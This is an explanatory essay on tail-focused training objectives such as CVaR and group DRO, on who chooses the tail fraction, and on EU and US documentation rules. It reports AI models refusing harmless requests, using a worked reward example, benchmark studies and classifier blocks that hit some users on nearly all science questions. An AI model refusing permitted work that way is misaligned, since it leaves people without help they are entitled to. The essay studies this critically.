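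These weights apply to subjects rather than to the worst cases. The automatic rule that Li and colleagues propose even does the reverse of tail-focused training, weighting each subject by one over the square root of its loss, so a subject with four times the loss gets half the weight. With code added to the mixture and eight times as much training, the rule raised scores on five tests by 7.8 points on average. This is good evidence that weights can change a language model substantially, but it doesn't support giving high-loss data more weight.

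Findings on hard examples are mixed. *DataFlex* (2026) describes work by Sow and colleagues in which giving more weight to high-loss samples sped up training and improved the results. In *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), a small GPT-2 model learned fastest when training focused on hard examples for the first 2,000 of 10,000 steps. Keeping that focus for longer reduced the benefit and could even slow training. The suggested reason is that some tokens are unpredictable, so their losses stay high and extra weight on them only adds noise.

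In reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses in every round, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model prevents it from earning the highest possible reward on everything. Both make the tail fraction α likely to have a lasting effect, which fits the safety results for Pythia-70M. Training for many passes over a fixed set of preference pairs is closer to the conditions in which the effect of weights fades. Developers could check whether α has a lasting effect by training at two values of α and comparing the models' answers, with two runs at the same α as a baseline.

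### When the majority pays

Who ends up worse off depends on what the objective compares. Group DRO usually lowers accuracy slightly for larger groups. In the early-stopping experiment on CelebA, average accuracy was 91.8% under group DRO, compared with 94.6% under ordinary training.

Blond men are the smallest group in that dataset, at 0.85% of the photographs. The following figures assume that both models have their highest error rate on blond men and that the test photographs have the same mix of groups. In 10,000 photographs, group DRO makes about 54 fewer errors on blond men and about 330 more on everyone else, or about six additional errors for each one it prevents. The tradeoff looks different in rates, because the error rate for blond men falls from 75% to about 12%, while the rate for everyone else rises from about 5% to 8%.

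A utilitarian who considers all errors equally bad would reject this exchange, and someone who follows maximin would accept it. Misjudging hair colour does little harm, but the arithmetic would be the same for a medical test. Improving accuracy on the worst group doesn't always lower the average, however. On the bird photographs, with a strong penalty on large parameters, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 21.3% to 84.6% and average accuracy from 95.7% to 96.6%.

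Tail-focused training over single responses disadvantages people with ordinary requests, who may get slightly worse or less fluent answers. Adversarial training has a similar effect when it lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. There are many of these users and each loses little, so a test of the worst cases won't detect their loss.

### When harmless requests are refused

Some users get a refusal where ordinary training would have given them an answer. Suppose a question sounds dangerous but is nearly always innocent. A full answer earns a reward of 10 in 95% of samples, and in the other 5% it includes something harmful and earns −20. A refusal always earns 2. Answering earns 8.5 on average, so ordinary training favours it. The CVaR of answering is 10 − 1.5/α when α is at least 0.05, which is 2.5 at α = 0.2 and −5 at α = 0.1. Training on CVaR therefore favours a refusal once α is below about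 0.19.

The annotators could also cause or prevent this refusal. If they had disliked needless refusals enough for the reward model to score this one at −6, the model would refuse only when α was below about 0.09. A written rule telling them never to accept answers on the topic would have the opposite effect. So when a deployed model refuses a harmless question, an observer can't tell from the refusal alone whether α, the data or the rules caused it.

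Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks, most of them harmless, through six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. The classic tests of over-refusal, which use safe prompts that look unsafe, were close to saturated, so they no longer show much about how cautious a model is. The remaining refusals tended to be of requests for something usable, such as instructions or code. When Jordan rewrote 265 of these refused requests to ask for an explanation of the same topic, the models consistently answered 263. Some of the original requests were controversial, so not every refusal was a mistake, but caution seems to hinder people who want to do something more than it hinders people who want to understand it.

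Some refusals come from classifiers, not the language model. Developers often add these separate programs to screen requests and block suspicious ones. Jordan counted these blocks separately from the models' own refusals because nothing a user says later in the conversation can change them. The tail setting used to train the language model can't explain these blocks.

A developer can therefore make the model permissive and the classifiers strict. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Anthropic gave the cybersecurity classifiers for the later Claude Fable 5.1 a "wider safety margin" and accepts that they will block some benign uses. That margin reflects how much harm the company will tolerate, much as a tail fraction might, but the company can change the margin without retraining the language model.

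The burden of such a margin can be very uneven. When the classifiers blocked a request to Claude Fable 5, released in mid-2026, an older model could answer instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no such fallback. But according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, and another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. A low average refusal rate can therefore hide a group of users who get almost no answers from the model they chose. Average loss has the same weakness, which led researchers to look beyond it.

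Some evidence suggests that tail-focused training itself makes models less helpful. In Chittepu and colleagues' experiments, the model trained with CVaR was safer than the one trained with ordinary Safe RLHF but scored lower on helpfulness. However, that score doesn't count refusals, and the two training methods differed in the form of the safety limit as well as in their emphasis on the tail.

Risk-conditioned RLHF would allow a cleaner test, because researchers can change α while keeping the training data, the written rules and most of the parameters the same. They could give one such model the same harmless prompts at several values of α, without a classifier screening the prompts, and count the refusals for each topic.

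## Who chooses the setting in practice

Several parties usually help determine a tail setting. Researchers publish a setting with a new method, programmers may build it into a library, an engineer keeps or changes it during training, and a company decides whether to release the model. Any of them can settle the number without considering what value judgment it should reflect.

### Published values and their reasons

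| Source | Setting | Where it appears | Reason given | Affected people consulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues, film reviews | α = 0.4 | Appendix | None | None reported |
| Chaudhary and colleagues, Wikipedia comments | α = 0.2 | Appendix | None | None reported |
| Liu and colleagues | α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 | Main text | A few values that cover the whole range | None reported |
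| Mądry and colleagues, handwritten digits | Radius of 0.3 | Main text | A limit on each pixel roughly stands in for visual similarity | None reported |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Two groups | Main text | The simulation mixed two groups | No; GPT-4 or fixed rules supplied the preferences |

The first two rows, which come from safety training, are the hardest to explain. Chaudhary and colleagues don't explain why the tail should be half as large for Wikipedia comments as for film reviews. They compared three values of α on film reviews, and 0.4 gave the lowest reward and the most fluent text. They may have chosen it for fluency, but they don't say so, and they published no such comparison for Wikipedia comments.

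The paper also includes a checklist in which the conference asked its authors whether they had specified all their training details, including how they chose the hyperparameters (settings that people fix before training). They answered yes and pointed to their datasets, models and computing resources, none of which explains the choice of α.

Liu and colleagues' reason for their five values suits an experiment, where trying a wide range shows how a method behaves, but it doesn't help a hospital choose one value from that range. Similarly, Mądry and colleagues' reason for limiting changes to each pixel explains why there should be a radius, but not why it should be 0.3.

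Chakraborty and colleagues justify their moral rule more fully than their choice of how many groups to use. They take the rule, maximin, from the economist Amartya Sen's work on social choice. The number of groups came from their experiment, in which they mixed 60 simulated users from two groups and set the algorithm to look for two. It had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds, but in a real population researchers would not know in advance how many groups there are or who belongs to each.

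Ziegler and colleagues justified the filter threshold in their story-writing experiment more fully, by tying it to a stated limit on how much quality could be lost. The researchers still chose that limit, and the human raters only helped them meet it.

Researchers can sometimes justify leaving the choice open. Judson and Feigenbaum (2022), in *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters*, observe that algorithm designers in computer science often make an effect adjustable and leave the setting to whoever applies the algorithm, either because they can't know where people will use it or because the right amount of the effect is a matter of opinion. Judson and Feigenbaum add that researchers may get less professional reward for studying which value to use than for proving a new theorem. The mathematical notation can also make a value look like part of the proof when it is a social judgment.

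### When nobody changes the default

Programmers seldom write a training method from scratch. Chaudhary and colleagues adapted code from TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models. They list eight settings for ordinary reinforcement learning and three for their own method, and they left everything else at the library's defaults. Because of a fault in the code they inherited, changing the random seed had no effect in the first stage of training, so they could not report how much that stage's results varied.

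Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, argues that an inherited default is still a human choice, because somebody must have picked it, even if the person who runs the system has never looked at it. He defines a hyperparameter as anything that governs a system's behaviour and that people fix before the system processes its task. On this view, a system with 50 hyperparameters, 48 of them at library defaults, contains 50 human-set values, not two. Kriuk therefore objects to papers that describe their settings only as "standard values".

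The argument also applies to the plain average. PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, averages the losses in a batch by default, so an engineer who has never heard of CVaR trains at α = 1. Kriuk counts structural decisions as well as numbers, so in his terms having no tail setting is also a choice.

This is hard to dispute as a claim about where values come from, but its implications for responsibility are less clear. Torchvision, PyTorch's companion library for images, includes a focal-loss function with a default exponent of γ = 2. Lin and colleagues found this value best for detecting objects in photographs, and the library's maintainers chose it as a convenient starting point. If an engineer then chooses the function to find a rare disease in medical scans and never changes γ, none of these people has judged whether γ = 2 suits the disease.

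Kriuk's argument is conceptual, and he offers no data on how often engineers examine defaults. He also concedes that a simple count gives trivial and important settings equal weight, and that weighting them by importance requires another human judgment. Weighting matters in practice because an engineer can't deliberate over every value in a large system. A tail setting deserves attention when changing it would change who gets bad results.

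Automatic methods don't remove the human choice either. Kriuk warns that a mechanism for setting one hyperparameter often has hyperparameters of its own. Risk-conditioned RLHF lets someone pick α after training, but its developer must still choose the range of α, the values to train on and the number of parameter sets.

### What the engineer changes

An engineer can change the effective tail fraction without changing α, by changing the batch size. Risk-averse RLHF multiplies the batch size by α and rounds up to get the number of completions it keeps. Chaudhary and colleagues had to reduce the batch size to eight for their test with the larger model GPT-J because their graphics card had limited memory. If α stayed at 0.4, the method kept four of the eight completions, so the real tail fraction was 0.5. At α = 0.2, it would have kept two, a fraction of 0.25. The memory limit would have made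 training less focused on the tail than the published α indicates.

Choosing a setting by its validation score can lead to overtuning. Judson and Feigenbaum warn of this problem, in which researchers find values that are ideal for their benchmark but may not work elsewhere. The risk is especially high for tail settings when failures are rare. If a validation set of 10,000 prompts contains five severe failures, two or three answers can make one value of α look better than another.

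### Choosing the tail by choosing the data

The mixture of training data can have the same effect as a tail setting. For the Wikipedia task, Chaudhary and colleagues sampled comments so that 30% of the training examples were toxic. If only 10% of comments are toxic in normal use, each toxic comment has three times its normal weight in training, and each harmless one has 0.78 times. In the reweighting form of CVaR, the opponent can triple an example's weight only if α is one third or lower. A developer who trained on this mixture with a plain average, without setting α, would therefore give toxic comments the maximum weight CVaR allows at α = 1/3.

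Adding red-team prompts, which testers write to provoke bad behaviour, can change the weighting much more. Suppose a developer adds 1,000 of them to 9,000 ordinary prompts, and one in 10,000 requests from real users is similar. The red-team prompts make up 10% of the training data but 0.01% of real use, so each counts 1,000 times as much as it would if the data matched real use. CVaR at α = 0.2 multiplies a weight by at most five.

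A data mixture gives extra weight to the kinds of cases that someone thought to include, while CVaR gives extra weight to the cases the model currently handles worst. The mixture can therefore miss an unexpected failure, but it won't emphasize outliers that nobody meant to emphasize.

The people who prepare the data also help choose the setting. For their web-text task, Chaudhary and colleagues used RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset built by drawing 25,000 sentences from each quarter of a toxicity scale. Very toxic sentences almost certainly make up much less than a quarter of ordinary web text, so this sampling had already enlarged the tail. Perspective API, an automatic service, scored the sentences for toxicity. Chaudhary and colleagues then set the line between toxic and non-toxic at 0.5 and resampled the data to make 30% of the training prompts toxic. Each step affected how much weight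 the worst text received before anyone applied α.

The choice of labels matters in the same way. The Wikipedia data had separate labels for toxic comments, severely toxic comments, threats, insults, obscenity and identity-based hate. The researchers used only the broad toxic label to build their dataset, so they counted a threat of violence the same as a rude remark when setting the mixture.

### What a release decision can settle

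A team that approves a release can influence α without ever seeing it. Liu and colleagues trained five models with risk-averse RLHF on the safety task. If a company required an average safety score of at least 7 on the worst 20% of responses, only the models trained at α = 0.1 and 0.3 would pass. If it instead required an average of at least 9 on the worst 80%, every model except the one trained at 0.9 would pass. An engineer whose model failed the first test would have an obvious reason to lower α and try again. The release rule would then determine the setting, even if the people who wrote it had never discussed tail fractions.

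The team can also leave the model unchanged and adjust the systems around it, as Anthropic did when it gave the classifiers for one of its models a wider safety margin. This divides the decision between people who may not know about each other's choices. A training engineer might pick a small α because no filter is planned, and a product team might then add a strict filter because it assumes the model is permissive. Users would get both layers of caution, although nobody had chosen that combination.

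Outsiders often can't reconstruct these decisions. Judson and Feigenbaum observe that companies increasingly keep hyperparameters private to protect their intellectual property. They cite GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 without disclosing many details of its hyperparameters, architecture and training method. When a developer publishes nothing about its objectives, outsiders can't infer from that whether it uses a tail-focused one.

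*Nemotron-Cascade* reports training its reward model on the average loss over preference pairs, but this doesn't show how other companies train theirs. Affiliations can also mislead. The paper on risk-averse RLHF lists its first author's employer as Amazon Web Services, but she did the work at Texas A&M University, so the paper isn't evidence of what Amazon does.

### Comparing the possible choosers

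| Chooser | What they know best | Whose interests they mainly represent |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | How the method behaves at different values | Other researchers, and users they have to imagine |
| Developer | The training data and what each value costs in quality | The company and its customers |
| Deploying company | What the product is for and how it has failed | Its customers and owners |
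| User | Their own needs and tolerance for mistakes | Themselves |
| Regulator | The law, and harms across many companies | The public, at least in principle |
| Affected public | What the harm is like for those who suffer it | Themselves, including people who never use the model |

A hospital that buys access to a language model knows much more than the developer about the danger of a wrong dose. But the developer has usually fixed the training objective before the hospital becomes a customer, and the same model may also serve a game studio. The hospital can add filters or choose another supplier, but it can't lower α for its own use.

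Users are good judges of the setting when they bear the consequences. Someone who wants unusual story ideas can reasonably accept more bad ones. Users are not good judges when the harm falls on someone else, since a person who wants help with a weapon would choose the most permissive setting. Liu and colleagues recognise this risk in their own method and recommend that, for medical, legal and emergency uses, users be restricted to a range of α that testing has shown to be safe. The company then makes the more important decision, which is where to set the limits of that range.

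They also say that nobody has solved how to choose α for a particular use. Citing a survey of CVaR outside finance, they report that people usually follow a regulation or compare the results of several candidate values. Work on energy systems often uses values between 0.1 and 0.01. The 0.4 and 0.2 in the first table are between two and 40 times as large. The larger values may be sensible, since training on a tiny tail is difficult, but an energy planner would consider α = 0.2 lenient.

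Regulators sometimes set a tail fraction. The international Basel standards for banks use CVaR at a 97.5% level, or α = 0.025, to measure the risk of trading losses. A bank's losses are all in money, so they are easier to compare than a needless refusal and a dangerous answer.

Cryptography is both a model and a warning for Judson and Feigenbaum. When the US standards agency NIST chose encryption methods to withstand future quantum computers, it invited researchers to attack each other's proposals. One candidate, Rainbow, reached a late round before a researcher broke its proposed settings in a weekend on a laptop. Public scrutiny worked well there because everyone wanted the same thing, and how much computing it takes to break a method is a factual question. But testing cannot show how many harmless requests a model should refuse to prevent one harmful answer. Regulators may also have their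 own aims. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exported encryption to short keys, which left sound methods too weak to stop attackers.

The 2020 US census is a closer parallel to choosing the tail setting. The Census Bureau added random noise to its statistics to protect people's privacy, and a number called ε, which it set to 19.61, determined how much accuracy it gave up. According to Judson and Feigenbaum, the loudest critics thought the Bureau had given up too much accuracy for too little privacy, but they didn't object to the trade itself. Some of the disputes over the method went to court. Because the Bureau made its choice openly, people had a specific number to contest, though they still didn't agree on it.

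Members of the public could take part more directly if the question were easier to understand. Judson and Feigenbaum compare ε, the radius in adversarial training, with the settings of an algorithm for fair search results, which fix the minimum and maximum number of results from each group near the top of a list. Anyone can debate whether at least three of the first ten results should show women. ε is much harder to discuss, because a small change to it can affect a model's answers in ways that nobody can list in advance.

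One way around this is to infer α from decisions that people do understand. Liu and colleagues mention that Gagne and Dayan (2021) fitted a CVaR model to people's choices to estimate how cautious they were. Suppose a gamble pays 10 or nothing with equal chances. For α of at least 0.5, its CVaR is 10 − 5/α. Someone who prefers a certain 4 to the gamble, but prefers the gamble to a certain 2, behaves as if α were between about 0.63 and 0.83.

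People's caution with their own winnings may not match the caution they want from a model that could hurt others, so the questions would have to describe the real trade-off. In the earlier example of a dangerous-sounding question, an answer helped 19 times for every time it did harm. A panel could discuss whether preventing that one harm is worth 19 needless refusals. With the rewards in that example, answering yes means choosing an α below about 0.19, and answering no means choosing a higher one. The panel would not need to know what α is. Somebody would still have to choose its members, and people who would suffer the harm might answer differently from those who would lose the help.

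## What developers are already asked to record

A panel can debate a tail setting only if someone has recorded it. The European Union already requires many developers to record how they trained a model and why. A tail setting plausibly belongs in those records, which the public has no right to see. US state laws and most voluntary documents focus on what a finished model does.

### The EU's record for general-purpose models

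The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies can build into their own products. *Annex XI* of the Act lists the technical documentation that the provider of such a model must keep. Much of it concerns architecture, data, computing power and energy use. The provider must also describe its training methods and explain the reasons and assumptions behind its main design choices. The two items closest to a tail setting are "what the model is designed to optimise for" and, as applicable, "the relevance of the different parameters".

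These rules apply to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. They don't cover models that developers use only for research before release, so researchers who test a tail-focused objective in a laboratory don't need to keep this record. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are also exempt if they meet certain conditions, unless the model poses a systemic risk, meaning it is capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Providers of systemic-risk models must also describe in detail any alignment and fine-tuning, the stages where most tail-focused safety training would take place.

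A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of the new version, and it then has to document only its own changes. But under the European Commission's guidelines, it generally becomes the provider only if the changes use more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Fine-tuning normally uses far less, so a company could retrain an open model on its worst responses and have no duty under these rules to record α.

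### Whether "parameters" includes a tail setting

The Act does not define "parameters". In machine learning the word usually means the numbers inside a model, and Annex XI uses it that way when it lists the "number of parameters" among the facts to record. That meaning makes little sense for the second item, because nobody can explain the relevance of each of several billion numbers.

Other EU laws suggest a better reading of "parameters". The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the "main parameters" of their recommender systems, meaning the criteria that determine what users see, and why some criteria count more than others. If the AI Act uses the word similarly, a tail fraction may well be a parameter, because it determines how much weight the worst outcomes get relative to the rest.

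Even without this word, there is a case for including a tail setting. A model trained on the average reward and one trained on the worst fifth of rewards optimise for different things, so an accurate answer to the first item would have to distinguish them. It is less clear that the provider must give the exact value of α, because the Act requires detail "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", and providers initially decide which of their design choices are key.

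### What the documentation form asks

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) turns the legal list into a Model Documentation Form. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act, or they can comply in some other way. Two rows of the form cover the training process. In the first, the provider describes in about 400 words the main stages of training, what the model is meant to optimise for and the relevance of different parameters. In the second, it explains in about 200 words how and why it made its key design choices.

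That is little space to describe the whole training of a large model, but a tail setting needs only a sentence. A provider could write: "In the safety stage, training maximises the average reward of the worst 20% of responses in each batch, after 30 rounds on all responses and a gradual reduction." Those 28 words include the value of α, the unit and the schedule.

The form's own example is much less informative. It describes a model that first learns to predict the next word with the usual logarithmic loss, in one pass through the data. The model is then trained on human preferences for ten passes to align it with human values and make it more useful. The example gives the loss for the first stage but not for the second, where developers are more likely to use a tail-focused objective. A provider that trained equally on all its preference pairs could therefore use the same wording as one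 that trained only on the hardest tenth.

The row on reasons could reveal more. Chaudhary and colleagues published their values of α without giving a reason for choosing them. A provider that considered such a setting a key choice would have to give its reason, which would show whether the provider had fairness, severe harm, attackers or validation scores in mind.

### Who can read the answers

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers, and national authorities can get the information in both rows only by requesting it. National authorities must send their requests through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. The authorities must keep the answers confidential and protect trade secrets.

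Oliver and Bommasani encourage companies to consider publishing some of the information, but the code doesn't require it. Signatories must update the form when relevant details change and keep earlier versions for ten years after the model's release. If a provider recorded α, an investigator could therefore find out whether it had changed between versions.

Companies that build products on a model receive less information. *Annex XII*, the list that applies to them, covers the model's intended tasks, its architecture, its inputs and outputs, and the data used to train it. It doesn't cover training objectives or the reasons for design choices, and the two rows on training in the documentation form are not meant for these companies. They do receive a general description of how the provider processed its data, so they might learn that a provider had emphasised toxic comments by adding more of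 them to the data, but probably not that it had done so by lowering α.

Under the code, these companies can also request further information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and the provider should normally answer within 14 days. A company building a medical assistant could argue that it needs to know how the model's training treated rare, severe errors. The provider could reply that test results are enough, or that the training setting is a trade secret.

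### High-risk systems

The Act has a separate list, *Annex IV*, for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety functions in medical devices. Its wording on optimisation and parameters is almost identical, but it adds two items. The developer must state its assumptions about the people or groups it intends the system to be used on. It must also describe any trade-offs in the technical solutions it chose to meet the Act's requirements.

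Those requirements include both accuracy and robustness, so a developer that used adversarial training and accepted more errors on ordinary inputs would have to explain that trade-off. If it used the TRADES method, it would have to explain its choice of w.

None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) lists employment, education and law enforcement among the uses covered by the first date, and medical devices among the products covered by the second. Small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones called small mid-caps, may provide the Annex IV information on a simplified form.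 How much these companies disclose about a training objective will depend on how the Commission words that form.

Many high-risk systems will use a general-purpose model from another company. Their developers will have to state what the system optimises for, although Annex XII does not entitle them to know what the underlying model was trained to optimise. The Omnibus text partly addresses this by requiring the model's supplier and the developer to agree in writing on the information the developer needs to comply with the Act, which could include a tail setting. National authorities could also ask the AI Office to obtain this information from the model's provider.

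### Enforcement in late 2026

The Omnibus did not delay the rules for general-purpose models. Providers have had to keep the Annex XI record since 2 August 2025, though they have until August 2027 for models they released before that date. The AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the office can request documents, examine a model, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

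The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission wanted information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Questions about safety could cover training objectives, but because of the confidentiality rules, the public may never learn whether a provider disclosed a tail setting.

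### US law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release a new model, they must publish a short report on its intended uses, languages, types of output and restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and publish a framework for managing it.

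The law defines a kind of tail, catastrophic risk, as roughly the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must explain how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk and what they do about it. They might mention tail-focused training as a precaution, but the law doesn't require them to describe the training objective, and they may redact trade secrets.

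New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows the California law and also has no requirement on training objectives. It takes effect in January 2027. Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. Federal testing before release has focused on what finished models can do, but the testing agreements are not fully public, so outsiders can't rule out that testers also ask about training.

### Model cards and behaviour specifications

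Many developers publish documents that no law requires. The most common is the model card, a short factual summary of a model. Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, with a template that covers intended uses, test results for different groups and ethical considerations. The template also has a line for training algorithms, parameters and fairness constraints, where a developer could record α. But it focuses on how the finished model performs, and a developer could record α without explaining the choice of value.

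System cards, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish with major releases, are longer and consist largely of safety tests. They can show how often a model gave dangerous answers or refused harmless requests. These results are useful evidence about the tail, but readers can't infer the setting from them, just as they can't from a single refusal.

Behaviour specifications describe how a company wants its model to act. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 contains something close to a tolerance for rare harm. It says that Claude should decline some tasks even if only one in a thousand, or one in a million, of the people asking could use the answer to hurt others. It also says that other tasks are acceptable even if most people asking have bad intentions, because little harm could result.

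Members of the public can understand and criticise a rule like this much more easily than a value of α. But the rule doesn't reveal α, because a developer can produce the same behaviour by changing either α or the reward for harm. In the earlier example of a question that sounds dangerous, a helpful answer earns 10, a harmful one −20 and a refusal 2. If only one answer in a million does harm, training on CVaR favours a refusal only when α is below about 0.000004. Training on the plain average would also favour a refusal if the harmful answer earned about −8 million instead of −20.

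### Documents about the objective

Two proposals come closer to recording a tail setting. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues introduced Reward Reports in 2022 for systems that use reinforcement learning. The developer describes what the system is meant to optimise, who has a stake in it, how the reward and algorithm work, and how the system might fail, then updates the report as the system changes. A tail fraction fits into the description of the reward or the algorithm, and the updates would record later changes to it.

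In *Learning by Design*, Enni and Assent (2021) propose eight questions for developers to answer while they design a model. The questions cover its purpose, training data, data representation, type of model, optimisation objective, learning algorithm, output and evaluation. The fifth question, on the objective, is how competing models are compared. They write that the objective should reflect the different kinds of error a model can make and "their relative values", which a tail setting helps to determine.

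A developer could follow their worked example and train on the plain average without noticing that it is a choice. For an imaginary program that recognises objects in photographs, they choose a standard loss and add a penalty on large parameters. They explain that the loss improves the chance of correct predictions across the training set and that the penalty prevents the model from fitting the data too closely. They don't say why every photograph should count equally, or whether some mistakes are worse than others.

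The eight questions also separate the objective from the learning algorithm. Enni and Assent treat the algorithm as a way of searching for the best model, which doesn't itself determine how the model should behave. But in top-k training, a developer who recorded k under the objective and the batch size under the algorithm might never calculate α, which depends on both. The choice of when to stop training can matter just as much.

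An advantage of the method is that developers write down their reasons before they see the results. Enni and Assent compare this to registering a scientific experiment in advance. If an engineer wrote "α = 0.2, to protect the worst-served fifth of users" before training, readers could tell that the engineer did not invent the reason later to justify whichever value had the best validation score.

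Training code is the most reliable record of the number itself, because it also contains the batch size, the schedule and any default that nobody changed. It seldom explains why anyone chose them. The table compares what each kind of record would reveal:

| Record | Who can read it | Would it reveal a tail setting? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Model Documentation Form | Authorities, on request | Probably, if the provider considers it a key choice |
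| Annex IV file for high-risk systems | Authorities and official assessors | Probably, once the rules apply |
| Annex XII information | Companies that build on the model | No |
| California release report | Anyone | No |
| Model card | Usually anyone | Only if the developer adds it |
| System card | Anyone | Seldom, though it may show the effects |
| Behaviour specification | Anyone | No, though it may describe a tolerance for harm |
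| Reward Report | Anyone, if published | Probably |
| *Learning by Design* answers | Anyone, if published | Yes, with the reason, if the fifth answer is complete |
| Training code | Anyone, if released | Yes, usually without the reason |

### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 leading developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. This edition, published in December 2025, appears to be the latest.

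The fall in the average overstates the decline in disclosure. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. The set of companies also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the official summary, reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

One indicator directly covers training objectives. A company earns the point if it clearly explains the learning objective or the nature of the model update for every training stage it describes. About half the companies disclosed their training stages and objectives, fewer than in earlier editions. The researchers describe the indicators on training methods as largely unchanged, so this decline is better evidence of growing secrecy than the fall in the average is.

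The detailed scores show that Midjourney, Mistral and Anthropic were among the companies that didn't earn the point for objectives. Midjourney and Mistral earned nothing in the whole category, which includes data, computing power and training methods. Anthropic earned at most three points there, all for data acquisition.

Even a company that earned it may not have revealed a tail setting, because the wording seems to allow a statement such as "this stage made the model safer", which could be true for any value of α. The indicator for training code would be more informative, but Wan and colleagues found that only IBM had released code that let outsiders train and run its model.

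## Should the setting be documented like a policy?

Documenting a tail setting like a policy means stating its value, the reason for it and the date it was set, naming a person responsible, scheduling a review, and giving outsiders a way to object. A town does the same when it sets a speed limit. Most published settings fall well short. The tail fractions in risk-averse RLHF, for example, came with no reason and no plan for a review.

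Privacy researchers, bank regulators and finance ministries have dealt for longer with similar numbers, each of which sets how much of one good thing people give up for another.

### A public registry for privacy settings

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. An organisation adds random noise to its results, and the setting ε (epsilon) determines how much. Including one person's data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. Suppose an insurer studies some health statistics and has a 1% chance of turning someone down when the statistics leave out that person's record. Including the record can raise the chance to at most 1.1% at ε = 0.1 and 2.7% at ε = 1. At ε = 5 the multiplier is 148, so the guarantee rules out very little. A smaller ε protects people better but makes the statistics less accurate.

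Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019), in *Differential Privacy in Practice*, call ε "a placeholder for societal values". They interviewed people who had deployed differential privacy and found no consensus on how to choose ε. The chosen values varied widely, and organisations shared little about their reasons. The paper therefore proposed a public Epsilon Registry, where organisations would disclose ε and related choices. Engineers could use the registry to learn from one another, and it would put pressure on organisations with weak protection to improve it.

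Dwork and colleagues also explained why ε alone is not enough. A film service might apply a given ε to each film a customer watches or to the customer's whole viewing history. Applying it to each film can hide whether someone watched a particular film but not that they mostly watch pornography. A tail fraction has the same weakness, since α = 0.1 protects different things when applied to responses than when applied to people.

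The registry took six years to appear. OpenDP, an open-source project at Harvard, and the start-up Oblivious launched a version in September 2025. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) describes a prototype that contributed to it. The prototype lists 21 real uses of differential privacy by organisations such as Apple, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau. Its entries have three levels of detail. The lowest gives the organisation and the purpose, the middle adds ε and what it protects (a person, a household or a single event), and the highest adds technical details and the justification. Ten of the 21 entries reached the highest level.

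The researchers then watched 16 practitioners use the prototype for about an hour each. Participants picked out a good and a poor entry and planned a new project. They generally didn't judge ε without knowing what it protected, and a few also wanted to know how accurate the results were. Participants treated missing information as a bad sign, even though the researchers had told them that the levels measured transparency, not quality. One assumed that a gap concealed a worse decision.

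This suggests that organisations could gain respect by disclosing more. But the researchers recruited through their own professional contacts, and most participants were experts in differential privacy, so they probably cared more about such details than customers or managers would.

The plan for a permanent home is less settled. *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025), a draft report for the US standards agency NIST, describes a voluntary registry that NIST would host. An editorial board would check that entries were complete and plausible, but nobody would inspect an organisation's code. *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments*, a set of slides from February 2026, gave August 2026 as the approximate launch date at NIST. According to OpenDP's *References and resources*, the group was still revising the report in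 March. In August, the version history on the report's page still listed only the original draft, so the timetable appears to have slipped.

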